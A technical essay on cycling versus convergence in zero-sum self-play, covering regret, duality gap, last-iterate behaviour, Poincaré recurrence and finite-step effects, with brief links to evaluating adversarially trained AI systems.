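# Cycling and convergence in zero-sum self-play, and what they mean for evaluating adversarially trained AI

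## Zero-sum self-play, regret and two meanings of convergence

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Self-play trains an AI system for such a game against copies of itself or other agents that learn alongside it. If both learners have low regret, meaning that neither could have done much better by playing one fixed strategy throughout, then the average of the strategies they have played is close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. But their current strategies can circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it, even as their regret vanishes. This makes it misleading to describe the result as "converging to equilibrium", although *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) notes that researchers usually do. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos,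 Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) points out that an analysis of regret cannot distinguish a system that settles from one that cycles.

AI developers train several kinds of system this way. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) credits self-play with superhuman programs for Go, poker and Stratego. Image generators learn against discriminators, networks that try to tell generated images from real ones. Some language models now learn to resist attacks by training against an opponent rewarded for making them fail, as with OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

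### Games, equilibria and exploitability

A table of numbers is enough to describe a two-player zero-sum game. The entry $A_{ij}$ is what player 1 receives, and player 2 pays, when player 1 takes action $i$ and player 2 takes action $j$. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability. If player 1 uses the mixed strategy $x$ and player 2 uses $y$, player 1's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ such that, for every alternative $x$ and $y$,

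$$x^\top A y^* \;\le\; x^{*\top} A y^* \;\le\; x^{*\top} A y .$$

The middle quantity is the same at every equilibrium and is called the value of the game, $v$. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, player 1 has a strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least $v$, even if the opponent knows it in advance, and player 2 has a strategy that keeps player 1's average payoff to at most $v$.

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which the equilibrium requires randomness. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins one point if the coins match, and player 2 wins one point if they differ. Write $p$ for player 1's probability of heads and $q$ for player 2's. Player 1's expected payoff is then

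$$u(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

The only equilibrium is $p = q = \tfrac12$, and the value is 0. This equilibrium is interior, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability. If either player departs from one half, the opponent can win on average. For example, if player 1 shows heads 70% of the time, an opponent who always shows tails wins an average of 0.4 points per game. This 0.4 is the exploitability of player 1's strategy, the most an opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game. In matching pennies, exploitability is $|2p-1|$ for player 1 and $|2q-1|$ for player 2.

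Adding the two players' exploitabilities gives a measure of how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, known as the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y) = \max_{x'} x'^\top A y \;-\; \min_{y'} x^\top A y' .$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy, as *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) states.

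A payoff close to $v$ does not show that the strategies are close to equilibrium, because the payoff can equal $v$ at infinitely many points that are not equilibria (Orabona, 2019, *Online Learning*). In matching pennies, if player 1 plays $p = \tfrac12$, the payoff is exactly 0 whatever player 2 does, even if player 2 shows heads every time and is as exploitable as possible. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap by two, so that it measures what a worst-case opponent earns when it plays each role half the time. Published exploitability figures can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same pair of strategies.

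### Regret and the learners that keep it low

Now let the two players meet for $T$ rounds, using strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$. Player 1's regret is the payoff of the best single strategy in hindsight minus the payoff that player 1 actually got, and player 2's is the mirror image:

$$R_1 = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} x^\top A y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad R_2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top A y_t - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top A y .$$

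The comparison holds the opponent's moves fixed, ignoring how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative. A learner is no-regret if its average regret, $R/T$, goes to zero whatever the opponent does. Against an adversarial opponent, the best total regret any learner can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

The obvious way to learn would be to play whichever strategy has the best record so far. This is unstable, since a small change in the record can flip the choice from one action to another, and an opponent can exploit the jumps. Follow the regularised leader (FTRL) steadies it with a penalty:

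$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \sum_{s=1}^{t} x^\top A y_s - \frac{h(x)}{\eta} \Big\}.$$

The first term is the total payoff that $x$ would have earned so far. The penalty $h$ is a convex function, usually smallest when all actions are equally likely, so it keeps play mixed. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much weight past payoffs get relative to the penalty. Player 2 follows the same rule with the sign of the payoffs reversed. Each choice of $h$ gives a different FTRL algorithm, and most of the literature uses one of two choices.

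With the entropy penalty $h(x) = \sum_a x_a \log x_a$, FTRL becomes multiplicative weights. After each round, the learner multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta (A y_t)_a}$, where $(A y_t)_a$ is the payoff that the action would have earned, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With the Euclidean penalty $h(x) = \tfrac12 \lVert x \rVert^2$, it becomes a form of gradient descent-ascent, in which one player climbs the payoff function while the other descends it. For matching pennies, as long as neither probability hits 0 or 1, the Euclidean rule is just

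$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(2q_t - 1), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t - \eta\,(2p_t - 1).$$

Player 1 wants to match, so $p$ rises whenever player 2 favours heads. Player 2 wants to differ, so $q$ falls whenever player 1 favours heads. The change in $p$ depends only on $q$, and the change in $q$ only on $p$, so a deviation of $p$ from one half does not directly push $p$ back.

If the steps of multiplicative weights become smaller and smaller while their number grows to match, the limit is a differential equation, the replicator dynamics, which biologists use as a model of natural selection. An action's probability grows at a rate proportional to how much better than average it is doing. In matching pennies, with time measured in units of $\eta$:

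$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -2q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the average regret of continuous-time FTRL is at most $\Omega/t$, where $\Omega$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the penalty. This is much faster than the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate available to a learner that moves in discrete steps. If a discrete learner keeps its learning rate $\eta$ fixed, the general guarantee only brings average regret down to the order of $\eta$. To push it to zero against every opponent, the learner has to shrink $\eta$ as play goes on, or set it in advance for a known number of rounds. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that the discrete and continuous versions also differ in other respects, contrary to what researchers had expected.

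### Why the averages approach equilibrium

The link between regret and equilibrium takes only a few lines. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the time averages of the two players' strategies, $\bar x = \frac1T \sum_t x_t$ and $\bar y = \frac1T \sum_t y_t$. Add the two regrets together. The payoffs that the players actually received appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel:

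$$R_1 + R_2 = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} x^\top A y_t - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top A y .$$

Divide by $T$. Because the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, the average payoff of $x$ against all the $y_t$ is the same as its payoff against their average $\bar y$, and likewise for $\bar x$. So

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{T} = \max_x x^\top A \bar y - \min_y \bar x^\top A y = \mathrm{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y).$$

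This is an equality. If both average regrets go to zero, so does the gap of the averaged strategies. The usual citation is Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Cai and colleagues prove the same equality for networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours.

*Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) shows that multiplicative weights, suitably tuned, has average regret of at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n / T} + \ln n / T$ after $T$ rounds, where $n$ is the number of actions and losses run from 0 to 1. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.012. Payoffs in matching pennies span two points instead of one, so the bound doubles to about 0.024 for each player, and the gap of the averaged strategies is at most about 0.05.

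The players' average payoffs also approach the value of the game, $v$. If player 1 has low regret, player 1 must have earned nearly $v$ or more per round on average. If player 2 also has low regret, player 1 can't have earned much more than $v$. A developer who watches only the average reward during training would therefore see it level off at $v$, whether or not the strategies were still changing.

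### The last iterate

The derivation involves sums over all the rounds and never mentions the strategy held at any particular moment. The last iterate, the strategy at the current step, could be anywhere. A scripted sequence in matching pennies shows how bad it can be:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff to player 1 | Who wants to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | +1 | Player 2 |
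| 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 | Player 1 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 | Player 2 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 | Player 1 |

The loser of each round switches, so after four rounds the players are back where they started. Over those four rounds, each player has shown heads half the time and has a total payoff of zero. Any fixed strategy would also have had a total payoff of zero, so both players have zero regret. Their average strategies are exactly at the equilibrium, with a gap of 0, but the strategies they use in each round have a gap of 2, the largest the game allows.

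Real learners can behave similarly. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Bailey and Piliouras ran the Euclidean rule on matching pennies for 5,000 steps with $\eta = 0.15$. They proved that in two-action games with an interior equilibrium, this learner's total regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so its average strategy converges to the equilibrium, while the strategies it actually plays spiral outward to the edge of the strategy space. In the idealised continuous-time version, almost every path instead returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Other no-regret learners do settle at equilibrium, so low regret is compatible with either outcome.

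The problem is that regret compares a player only with a single fixed strategy. A stricter quantity, dynamic regret, compares the player in each round with the best response to what the opponent did in that round. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that the two players' dynamic regrets add up to the sum of the gaps over all rounds. In the scripted sequence above, that sum grows by 2 every round. Cai and colleagues note that no learner can guarantee low dynamic regret against an arbitrary opponent. Whether the strategies settle depends on how the two particular learners interact.

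"Convergence" therefore needs a qualifier. Average-iterate convergence means that the gap of the averaged strategies goes to zero, and last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current strategies goes to zero. For a finite table of actions, last-iterate convergence is equivalent to the current strategies approaching the set of equilibria (*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, 2026). Best-iterate convergence lies between the two and guarantees only that some strategy pair along the way was close to equilibrium. This is less useful than it sounds because one still has to identify that pair.

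Rudolph and colleagues describe how a player can use the average: at the start of each game, the player draws one past strategy at random and plays it until that game ends. In the scripted sequence, half of player 1's past strategies are "always heads" and half are "always tails", so a new draw for each game amounts to tossing a fair coin. An opponent who knows the whole collection but not the current draw gains nothing. If player 1 instead draws once and keeps the result for good, they are left with "always heads" or "always tails", and an opponent who notices wins every game.

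The procedure is awkward for a neural network. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, describe the two usual workarounds. One is to store many snapshots of the network and sample among them, which quickly takes a lot of computing resources in large games. The other is to train a second network to imitate the average, which adds error. Developers normally deploy a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one moment of training.

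The guarantee about averages does not cover such a checkpoint. If $p$ and $q$ circle the equilibrium smoothly, player 1's exploitability $|2p-1|$ falls to zero twice in each lap, as $p$ passes through one half, and rises again in between. The deployed player's exploitability therefore depends on when training stopped.

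## Why idealised learning returns to its starting point

The last iterate is easiest to study in continuous time, where learning steps are infinitely small and free of noise. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that when two FTRL learners play any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium in this setting, almost every path is recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. Matching pennies is small enough to work through by hand before the general proof.

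### One lap of matching pennies

Under the replicator dynamics, the equations for $p$ and $q$ imply that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\big[p(1-p)\big] = -2(2p-1)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\big[q(1-q)\big] = +2(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

The two rates cancel, so the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals $\tfrac1{16} = 0.0625$, and falls to zero at the edges of the strategy space. Players who start anywhere in between can therefore reach neither.

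Suppose they start at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, where the product is 0.0225. Player 1 shows heads too often, so player 2 shifts towards tails. Once player 2 favours tails, player 1 does better with tails too and follows. The first half of the lap looks like this:

| Time | $p$ | $q$ | Player 1's exploitability | Player 2's exploitability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
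| 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The second half of the lap is the same with heads and tails swapped. After about 8.0 time units, the players return to their starting point and begin an identical lap. With a learning rate of 0.01, each lap takes roughly 800 rounds. Player 1 is unexploitable for an instant at time 2.0, but player 2 is most exploitable at that moment, and the gap never drops below 0.8.

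Smaller orbits take less time. If $p = \tfrac12 + a$ and $q = \tfrac12 + b$, with $a$ and $b$ small, the equations reduce to $da/dt = b$ and $db/dt = -a$, which describe motion around a circle with period $2\pi$, or about 6.3. Large orbits pass near the edges, where probabilities change slowly, so an orbit that starts from $p = 0.99$ takes about 12.1.

The players' time-average strategies can reach an equilibrium that the players never play. Player 1's log-odds of heads, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change at the rate $2(2q-1)$. These log-odds return to their starting value after a full lap of the orbit, so over the lap $2q-1$ averages zero and $q$ averages exactly one half. The same argument applies to $p$.

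### The proof of recurrence

For the general case, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two players' current strategies. Let $s_i$ be player $i$'s scores, meaning the total payoff that each action would have earned so far. Continuous-time FTRL is then

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = r_i(x), \qquad x_i = \arg\max_{x_i'} \big\{ \langle s_i, x_i' \rangle - h_i(x_i') \big\},$$

where $r_i(x)$ lists what each of player $i$'s actions earns at this moment, $h_i$ is the penalty, and $\langle s_i, x_i' \rangle$ is the total score of the mixture $x_i'$. The two players may use different penalties.

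The proof begins with a change of coordinates. If all of a player's scores rise by the same amount, the player's strategy stays the same, so only the differences between scores matter. For each player, we pick one benchmark action and let $z$ record every other action's score minus the benchmark's. A player with $n$ actions then has $n-1$ coordinates. In matching pennies with the entropy penalty, player 1's single coordinate is the log-odds of heads.

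By Liouville's formula, the volume of a small cloud of starting points evolving in the space of score differences can change only if some coordinate's speed depends on that coordinate's own value. In this system, no coordinate's speed does. The speed of each of player 1's coordinates is the difference between two payoffs, which depends only on player 2's strategy, and player 1's coordinates determine only player 1's strategy. The cloud can therefore stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) shows this for a square of starting points in rock-paper-scissors. The square winds into a spiral because points on different orbits take different times to complete a lap, but it keeps its area.

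A cloud that keeps its volume can't collapse onto a point, but this doesn't yet prevent the players from settling. The volume stays constant in the space of score differences, and the map from there to strategies squashes distant points together. If the differences grew forever, the strategies could still converge. To rule this out, Mertikopoulos and colleagues use a constant of motion, a quantity that keeps its value along every path:

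$$G = \sum_{i} \Big[ h_i^*(s_i) - \langle s_i, x_i^* \rangle \Big], \qquad h_i^*(s_i) = \max_{x_i'} \big\{ \langle s_i, x_i' \rangle - h_i(x_i') \big\}.$$

Here $x^*$ is the interior equilibrium. For each player, $G$ takes the best penalised score available in hindsight and subtracts the score of the equilibrium strategy. Its rate of change works out as

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \underbrace{u_1(x_1,x_2) + u_2(x_1,x_2)}_{0} \;-\; u_1(x_1^*,x_2) \;-\; u_2(x_1,x_2^*).$$

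The first two terms cancel because the game is zero-sum. For the others to cancel, the equilibrium must be interior, meaning that each player uses every action with positive probability. Player 2 would do this only if all of those actions did equally well against $x_1^*$, so $u_1(x_1^*, x_2)$ equals the value of the game $v$ whatever player 2 does. By the same reasoning, $u_2(x_1, x_2^*)$ is always $-v$, so the total is zero.

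With the entropy penalty, $G$ is, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In matching pennies, $G$ is $-\tfrac12 \log[p(1-p)q(1-q)]$, a function of the conserved product. With the Euclidean penalty, $G$ tracks the squared distance from equilibrium as long as every action stays in use.

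Because $G$ is constant, the score differences stay bounded. If one action fell further and further behind another, the equilibrium strategy's score would fall ever further behind the best score, because the equilibrium strategy gives that action a fixed positive weight. $G$ would then grow without limit.

The last step is a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890 in his work on the three-body problem. The copies of a small cloud at times 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the same volume and lie in the same bounded region, so at least two of them must overlap. If we run those two backwards until the earlier one is at the start, the later one overlaps the original cloud, which means some points have returned to it. A refinement shows that the points that fail to return infinitely often have total volume zero. Since strategies vary continuously with score differences, the strategies return as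 well.

The two-player theorem holds for almost all starting points, but the exceptions can include a case that matters for self-play. If a learner plays a copy of itself and both start with the same strategy, symmetry keeps their strategies identical for ever. Such starting points have zero volume, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Boone and Piliouras treat this case for the replicator dynamics. The player's own strategy now affects its payoffs, but they prove that the dynamics still preserve volume because a symmetric zero-sum game has an antisymmetric payoff matrix. Recurrence then occurs if and only if the game has an interior equilibrium.

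Parts of the argument are much older than the FTRL theorem. According to Boone and Piliouras, Akin and Losert found the conserved quantity for zero-sum evolutionary games in 1984 but did not prove recurrence. Piliouras and Shamma proved recurrence for the replicator dynamics in 2014 by combining constant volume with bounded orbits.

### A spring without friction

Physical systems that conserve energy behave in the same way, and Bailey and Piliouras (2019) show in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* that the correspondence is exact. Under the Euclidean rule in matching pennies, player 1's deviation from one half corresponds to the position of a mass on a spring, player 2's deviation to its momentum, and the squared distance from equilibrium to its energy. The players' strategies move around a circle, and each lap takes $\pi$ time units whatever the circle's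 size, as long as the circle fits inside the strategy space.

In a general two-player game, the position is player 1's accumulated strategy, $X_1 = \int x_1\,dt$, and the momentum is player 1's score vector $s_1$. The energy is

$$H(X_1, s_1) = h_1^*(s_1) + h_2^*\big(s_2(0) - A^\top X_1\big),$$

where the first term acts as kinetic energy and the second as potential energy. Differentiating $H$ gives back the learning rule:

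$$\frac{dX_1}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial s_1} = x_1, \qquad \frac{ds_1}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial X_1} = A x_2.$$

These are Hamilton's equations, and any system that obeys them conserves energy and volume. Hofbauer found a Hamiltonian description of the replicator dynamics in two-player zero-sum games, and Bailey and Piliouras extended it to all of FTRL.

The definition of $H$ does not involve the equilibrium. But if the game has an interior equilibrium, $H$ and $G$ differ only by a constant, so conservation of energy keeps the players away from it. Bailey and Piliouras prove that their distance from it has a positive lower bound from every starting point except the equilibrium itself, whereas Poincaré's theorem allows an exceptional set of starting points. Continuous-time FTRL has no equivalent of friction, which a learning rule would need to make the players settle.

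### Games whose equilibria leave some actions out

If a game has no interior equilibrium, at least one action has zero probability in every equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that some equilibrium uses every action that appears in any equilibrium, and that all other actions earn strictly less than the value of the game against it. As long as the players still give those inferior actions some weight, the terms in $dG/dt$ no longer cancel, and $G$ falls. Because $G$ has a lower bound, it can't fall forever, so the probabilities of the inferior actions go to zero.

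Play therefore converges to the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria. A face is the set of strategies that use only certain actions. This face contains an equilibrium that uses every remaining action, and the players typically keep cycling around it. If the game's only equilibrium is pure, meaning each player always takes the same action, the face is a single point. The players then converge to that point, so the last iterate is as good as the time average.

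Boone and Piliouras give an example with a mixed equilibrium by adding a fourth action, fork, to rock-paper-scissors. Fork loses 10 points to each of the other three, and the only equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. A learner playing itself under the replicator dynamics soon abandons fork. If the initial probabilities of rock, paper, scissors and fork are $\tfrac3{16}$, $\tfrac5{16}$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$, the learner ends up cycling among the first three actions. If all four start at one quarter, it converges to the equilibrium. This convergence is a counterexample to Mertikopoulos and colleagues' description of a unique pure equilibrium as the only case in which FTRL converges. However, it depends on rock, paper and scissors starting with exactly equal probabilities, which symmetry then keeps equal. An imbalance among them would normally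 leave some cycling.

### Other ways of failing to settle

Recurrence is weaker than periodicity, in which the players return exactly to their starting point and repeat the same path. For example, suppose two separate pairs of Euclidean learners play matching pennies, with stakes $\sqrt2$ times as high in one game as in the other. Each pair moves around a circle, taking 3.14 time units per lap at the lower stakes and 2.22 at the higher. Because the ratio of these times is $\sqrt2$, which is irrational, the four players never all return to their starting points at once. But they do come close. The faster pair has completed 7.07 laps when the slower pair finishes its 5th, 16.97 when it finishes its 12th, and 41.01 when it finishes its 29th.

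Boone and Piliouras prove that when a single population plays a symmetric zero-sum game with three strategies and an interior equilibrium, every replicator orbit that starts in the interior is periodic, except the equilibrium itself. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026) extend this to four strategies in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*. They find two conserved quantities whose level surfaces intersect in closed loops, and each orbit must stay on one of them. They note that it is still largely unknown whether periodic orbits exist in larger games.

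A recurrent system can also be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point grow rapidly. Boone and Piliouras cite simulations by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, who found chaotic learning in a small zero-sum game. The players still return, but chaos makes it practically impossible to predict when.

The cycles in zero-sum games differ from limit cycles, which attract nearby paths. A nudge in matching pennies moves the players to a neighbouring orbit, where they stay, whereas in a game with a limit cycle they would drift back to the old one. The classic example of a game with a limit cycle is a three-action game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, which resembles rock-paper-scissors but isn't zero-sum. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's past play. In Shapley's game, this leads the players away from the only equilibrium and towards a cycle of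 six outcomes. The replicator dynamics approach the same cycle.

This is consistent with conservation of volume, which also holds in Shapley's game because that part of the proof never uses the zero-sum property. Without that property, $G$ is no longer constant, so score differences can grow without bound, and the attracting cycle runs along the edge of the strategy space. The time average also fails to converge. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, cite a proof that it fails to converge whenever fictitious play follows a repeating sequence of more than four outcomes in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium.

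Biggar and Papadimitriou also give an efficient test for whether a given cycle is stable, and show that the answer is the same for the replicator dynamics and a continuous version of fictitious play. One sufficient condition depends only on the players' preferences, which can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from one outcome to another whenever one player would gain by making that switch. If no arrow leads out of a cycle, the cycle attracts the replicator dynamics.

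Finally, players can diverge, as the Euclidean rule with finite steps does in matching pennies.

### Networks, harmonic games and changing payoffs

The proof extends beyond two players with exactly opposed payoffs. Mertikopoulos and colleagues apply it to networks in which each player plays zero-sum games against several neighbours and receives the sum of the payoffs. They also allow each player's payoffs to be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another. This changes the orbits, but they still recur because a weighted version of $G$ stays constant. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the result to games with several stages and hidden information by summing a similar quantity over all the situations in which a player must act.

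*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) covers games whose payoffs change as the players adapt, such as an evolving version of rock-paper-scissors. If the game evolves against the players, it can be modelled as additional players in a larger network. The replicator dynamics are again recurrent when that network has an interior equilibrium, and the time average still converges to equilibrium.

Harmonic games are a broader class in which the players' incentives conflict. In the simplest version, at any combination of actions, the gains and losses from every switch a player could make alone add up to zero across all players. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) proves recurrence in harmonic games for continuous-time multiplicative weights and conjectures it for the rest of FTRL. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) proves the conjecture. *The impact of uncertainty on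 regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that these orbits also conserve an energy that keeps them away from the edge, but that even slight noise breaks the conservation.

In harmonic games, low regret also guarantees less about average play. Joint play, averaged over time, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action, and they need not be Nash equilibria.

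Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the time average of the strategies may not converge to the equilibrium if the payoffs change over time. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, study games whose payoffs vary periodically while one interior equilibrium stays fixed. They prove that continuous-time FTRL is still recurrent in these games. Both conditions matter, because they also construct games that satisfy only one of them and in which gradient descent-ascent is not recurrent. But they show that changing only the scale of the payoffs in matching pennies can prevent the average from converging to the equilibrium.

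Changing stakes can keep a player's average strategy away from equilibrium. Suppose two Euclidean learners circle the equilibrium of matching pennies at a distance of 0.4, starting from $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$. The stakes are 1 while $p$ is above one half and 3 while it is below. The players cover the first half of the lap in 1.57 time units and the second half in 0.52. If the stakes repeat this schedule, every lap is the same, and player 1 spends three quarters of the time favouring heads. The average of $p$ over each lap is therefore about 0.63, and playing longer does not bring it closer to the equilibrium value of 0.5. At stakes of 1, an opponent who always shows tails would win about 0.25 points per game against this average.

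Both players still have vanishing regret. The usual argument that low regret leads to equilibrium doesn't apply here, because it assumes one fixed payoff matrix. When the payoffs change, rounds with high stakes count for more in the regret but not in the average strategy. However, Fiez and colleagues prove that the players' average payoffs converge to the average value of the games in one period.

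### How long a return takes

Poincaré's theorem puts no limit on how long the players take to return, but Kac's lemma gives an average. Suppose a volume-preserving motion eventually explores a whole region, and its position is checked once per time unit. If the motion starts inside a small target, the average time until its next visit is the volume of the region divided by the volume of the target. The average is shorter if the motion explores only part of the region.

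A target of width $\varepsilon$ in a $d$-dimensional region of width 1 has a volume of about $\varepsilon^d$, so return times can grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$. Two players with 11 actions each have 20 score differences in total. The constant $G$ removes one dimension, leaving 19. If nothing else restricts the motion, a return to within 10% in every direction takes around $10^{19}$ time units. A computer simulating a million time units per second would need about 300,000 years.

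The relevant $d$ is the number of dimensions the motion covers, which can be much smaller than the number of actions. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the replicator dynamics for symmetric zero-sum games as a set of coupled oscillators. The number of oscillators is half the rank of the payoff matrix, where rank is the number of independent patterns in the payoffs. A game with a thousand strategies but a payoff matrix of rank 2 has a single oscillator, so if it has an interior equilibrium, its orbits are closed loops. This also explains the periodic orbits that Yin and colleagues found with four strategies, because a four-strategy symmetric zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium has a payoff matrix of rank 2, unless all payoffs are zero.

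Motion with only a few independent frequencies can return close to its starting point quickly, even in a large system. Fiez and colleagues simulated 64 players in a network of matching-pennies games with periodically changing stakes, and displayed each player's strategy as the colour of one pixel in an 8-by-8 image. The initial image changed into other patterns, then approximately reappeared at time 6,226. If the motion had explored all 64 dimensions, the return time given by Kac's lemma would have been too long to simulate. The network in this run was sparse, so the players' motion probably had few independent frequencies.

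In large games without such structure, an observer might never see a return. The constancy of $G$ is easier to detect because it holds from the start. The players keep moving, but their distance from equilibrium, as measured by $G$, doesn't shrink.

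## What finite steps and noise do to the cycles

The recurrence proof assumes that the players move continuously and see exact payoffs. Real training programs update in finite steps, usually from a sample of games. The effect of finite steps is easiest to see in the game $f(x,y) = xy$, where one player chooses a number $x$ to minimize the product and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Matching pennies is the same game near its equilibrium, up to scale and labels, but its probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, while $x$ and $y$ are unbounded.

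### The outward spiral

If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t .$$

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. In continuous time the players follow a circle, but a finite step goes straight along the tangent and ends outside it.

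| Step size $\eta$ | Steps per lap | Growth in distance per lap | Steps to double the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 37% | 139 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 3.2% | about 13,900 |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.3% | about 1.39 million |

Making the step ten times smaller slows the outward spiral by a factor of a hundred per step, but no fixed step size stops it. The continuous-time model is therefore accurate for a few cycles but not over the long run. The recurrence proof does not carry over to simultaneous finite steps, because each step multiplies the area of any set of starting points by $1+\eta^2$, and Poincaré's theorem requires volume to be conserved.

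### Taking turns

Now suppose that the $x$ player moves first and the $y$ player responds to the new $x$. Only one subscript changes:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}.$$

These updates conserve $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$, as three substitutions show:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 - \eta x_{t+1}y_{t+1} = x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}y_t = x_{t+1}x_t + y_t^2 = x_t^2 + y_t^2 - \eta x_t y_t .$$

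When the players take turns updating with a step size $\eta$ below 2, they stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium, neither spiralling outward nor converging. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras found this behaviour in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019). Each half of the update shifts one coordinate by an amount that depends only on the other, which preserves area. At $\eta = 0.1$, the players' distance from equilibrium varies by only about 5% over a lap. At $\eta = 2$, the ellipse becomes two parallel lines and the distance is no longer bounded. If the maximising player moves first, the cross term in the ellipse's equation changes sign.

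They also have bounded total regret, even though the step size never shrinks. When players take turns, each $y_t$ meets both $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$. Since $y_t = (x_t - x_{t+1})/\eta$, those two meetings cost the $x$ player

$$x_t y_t + x_{t+1} y_t = \frac{x_t^2 - x_{t+1}^2}{\eta}.$$

Over many rounds nearly all of these terms cancel, so the regret against any fixed $\hat x$ is at most $(x_0 - \hat x)^2/\eta$ whatever the opponent does. This bound requires counting both meetings.

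Programs that solve large games have long updated the players' strategies in turn rather than all at once. Many of them use regret matching, which plays each action that has positive accumulated regret with a probability proportional to that regret. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* lists the poker programs Cepheus and Libratus among those that alternate, along with Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. According to *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026), alternation routinely makes such solvers ten to a hundred times faster.

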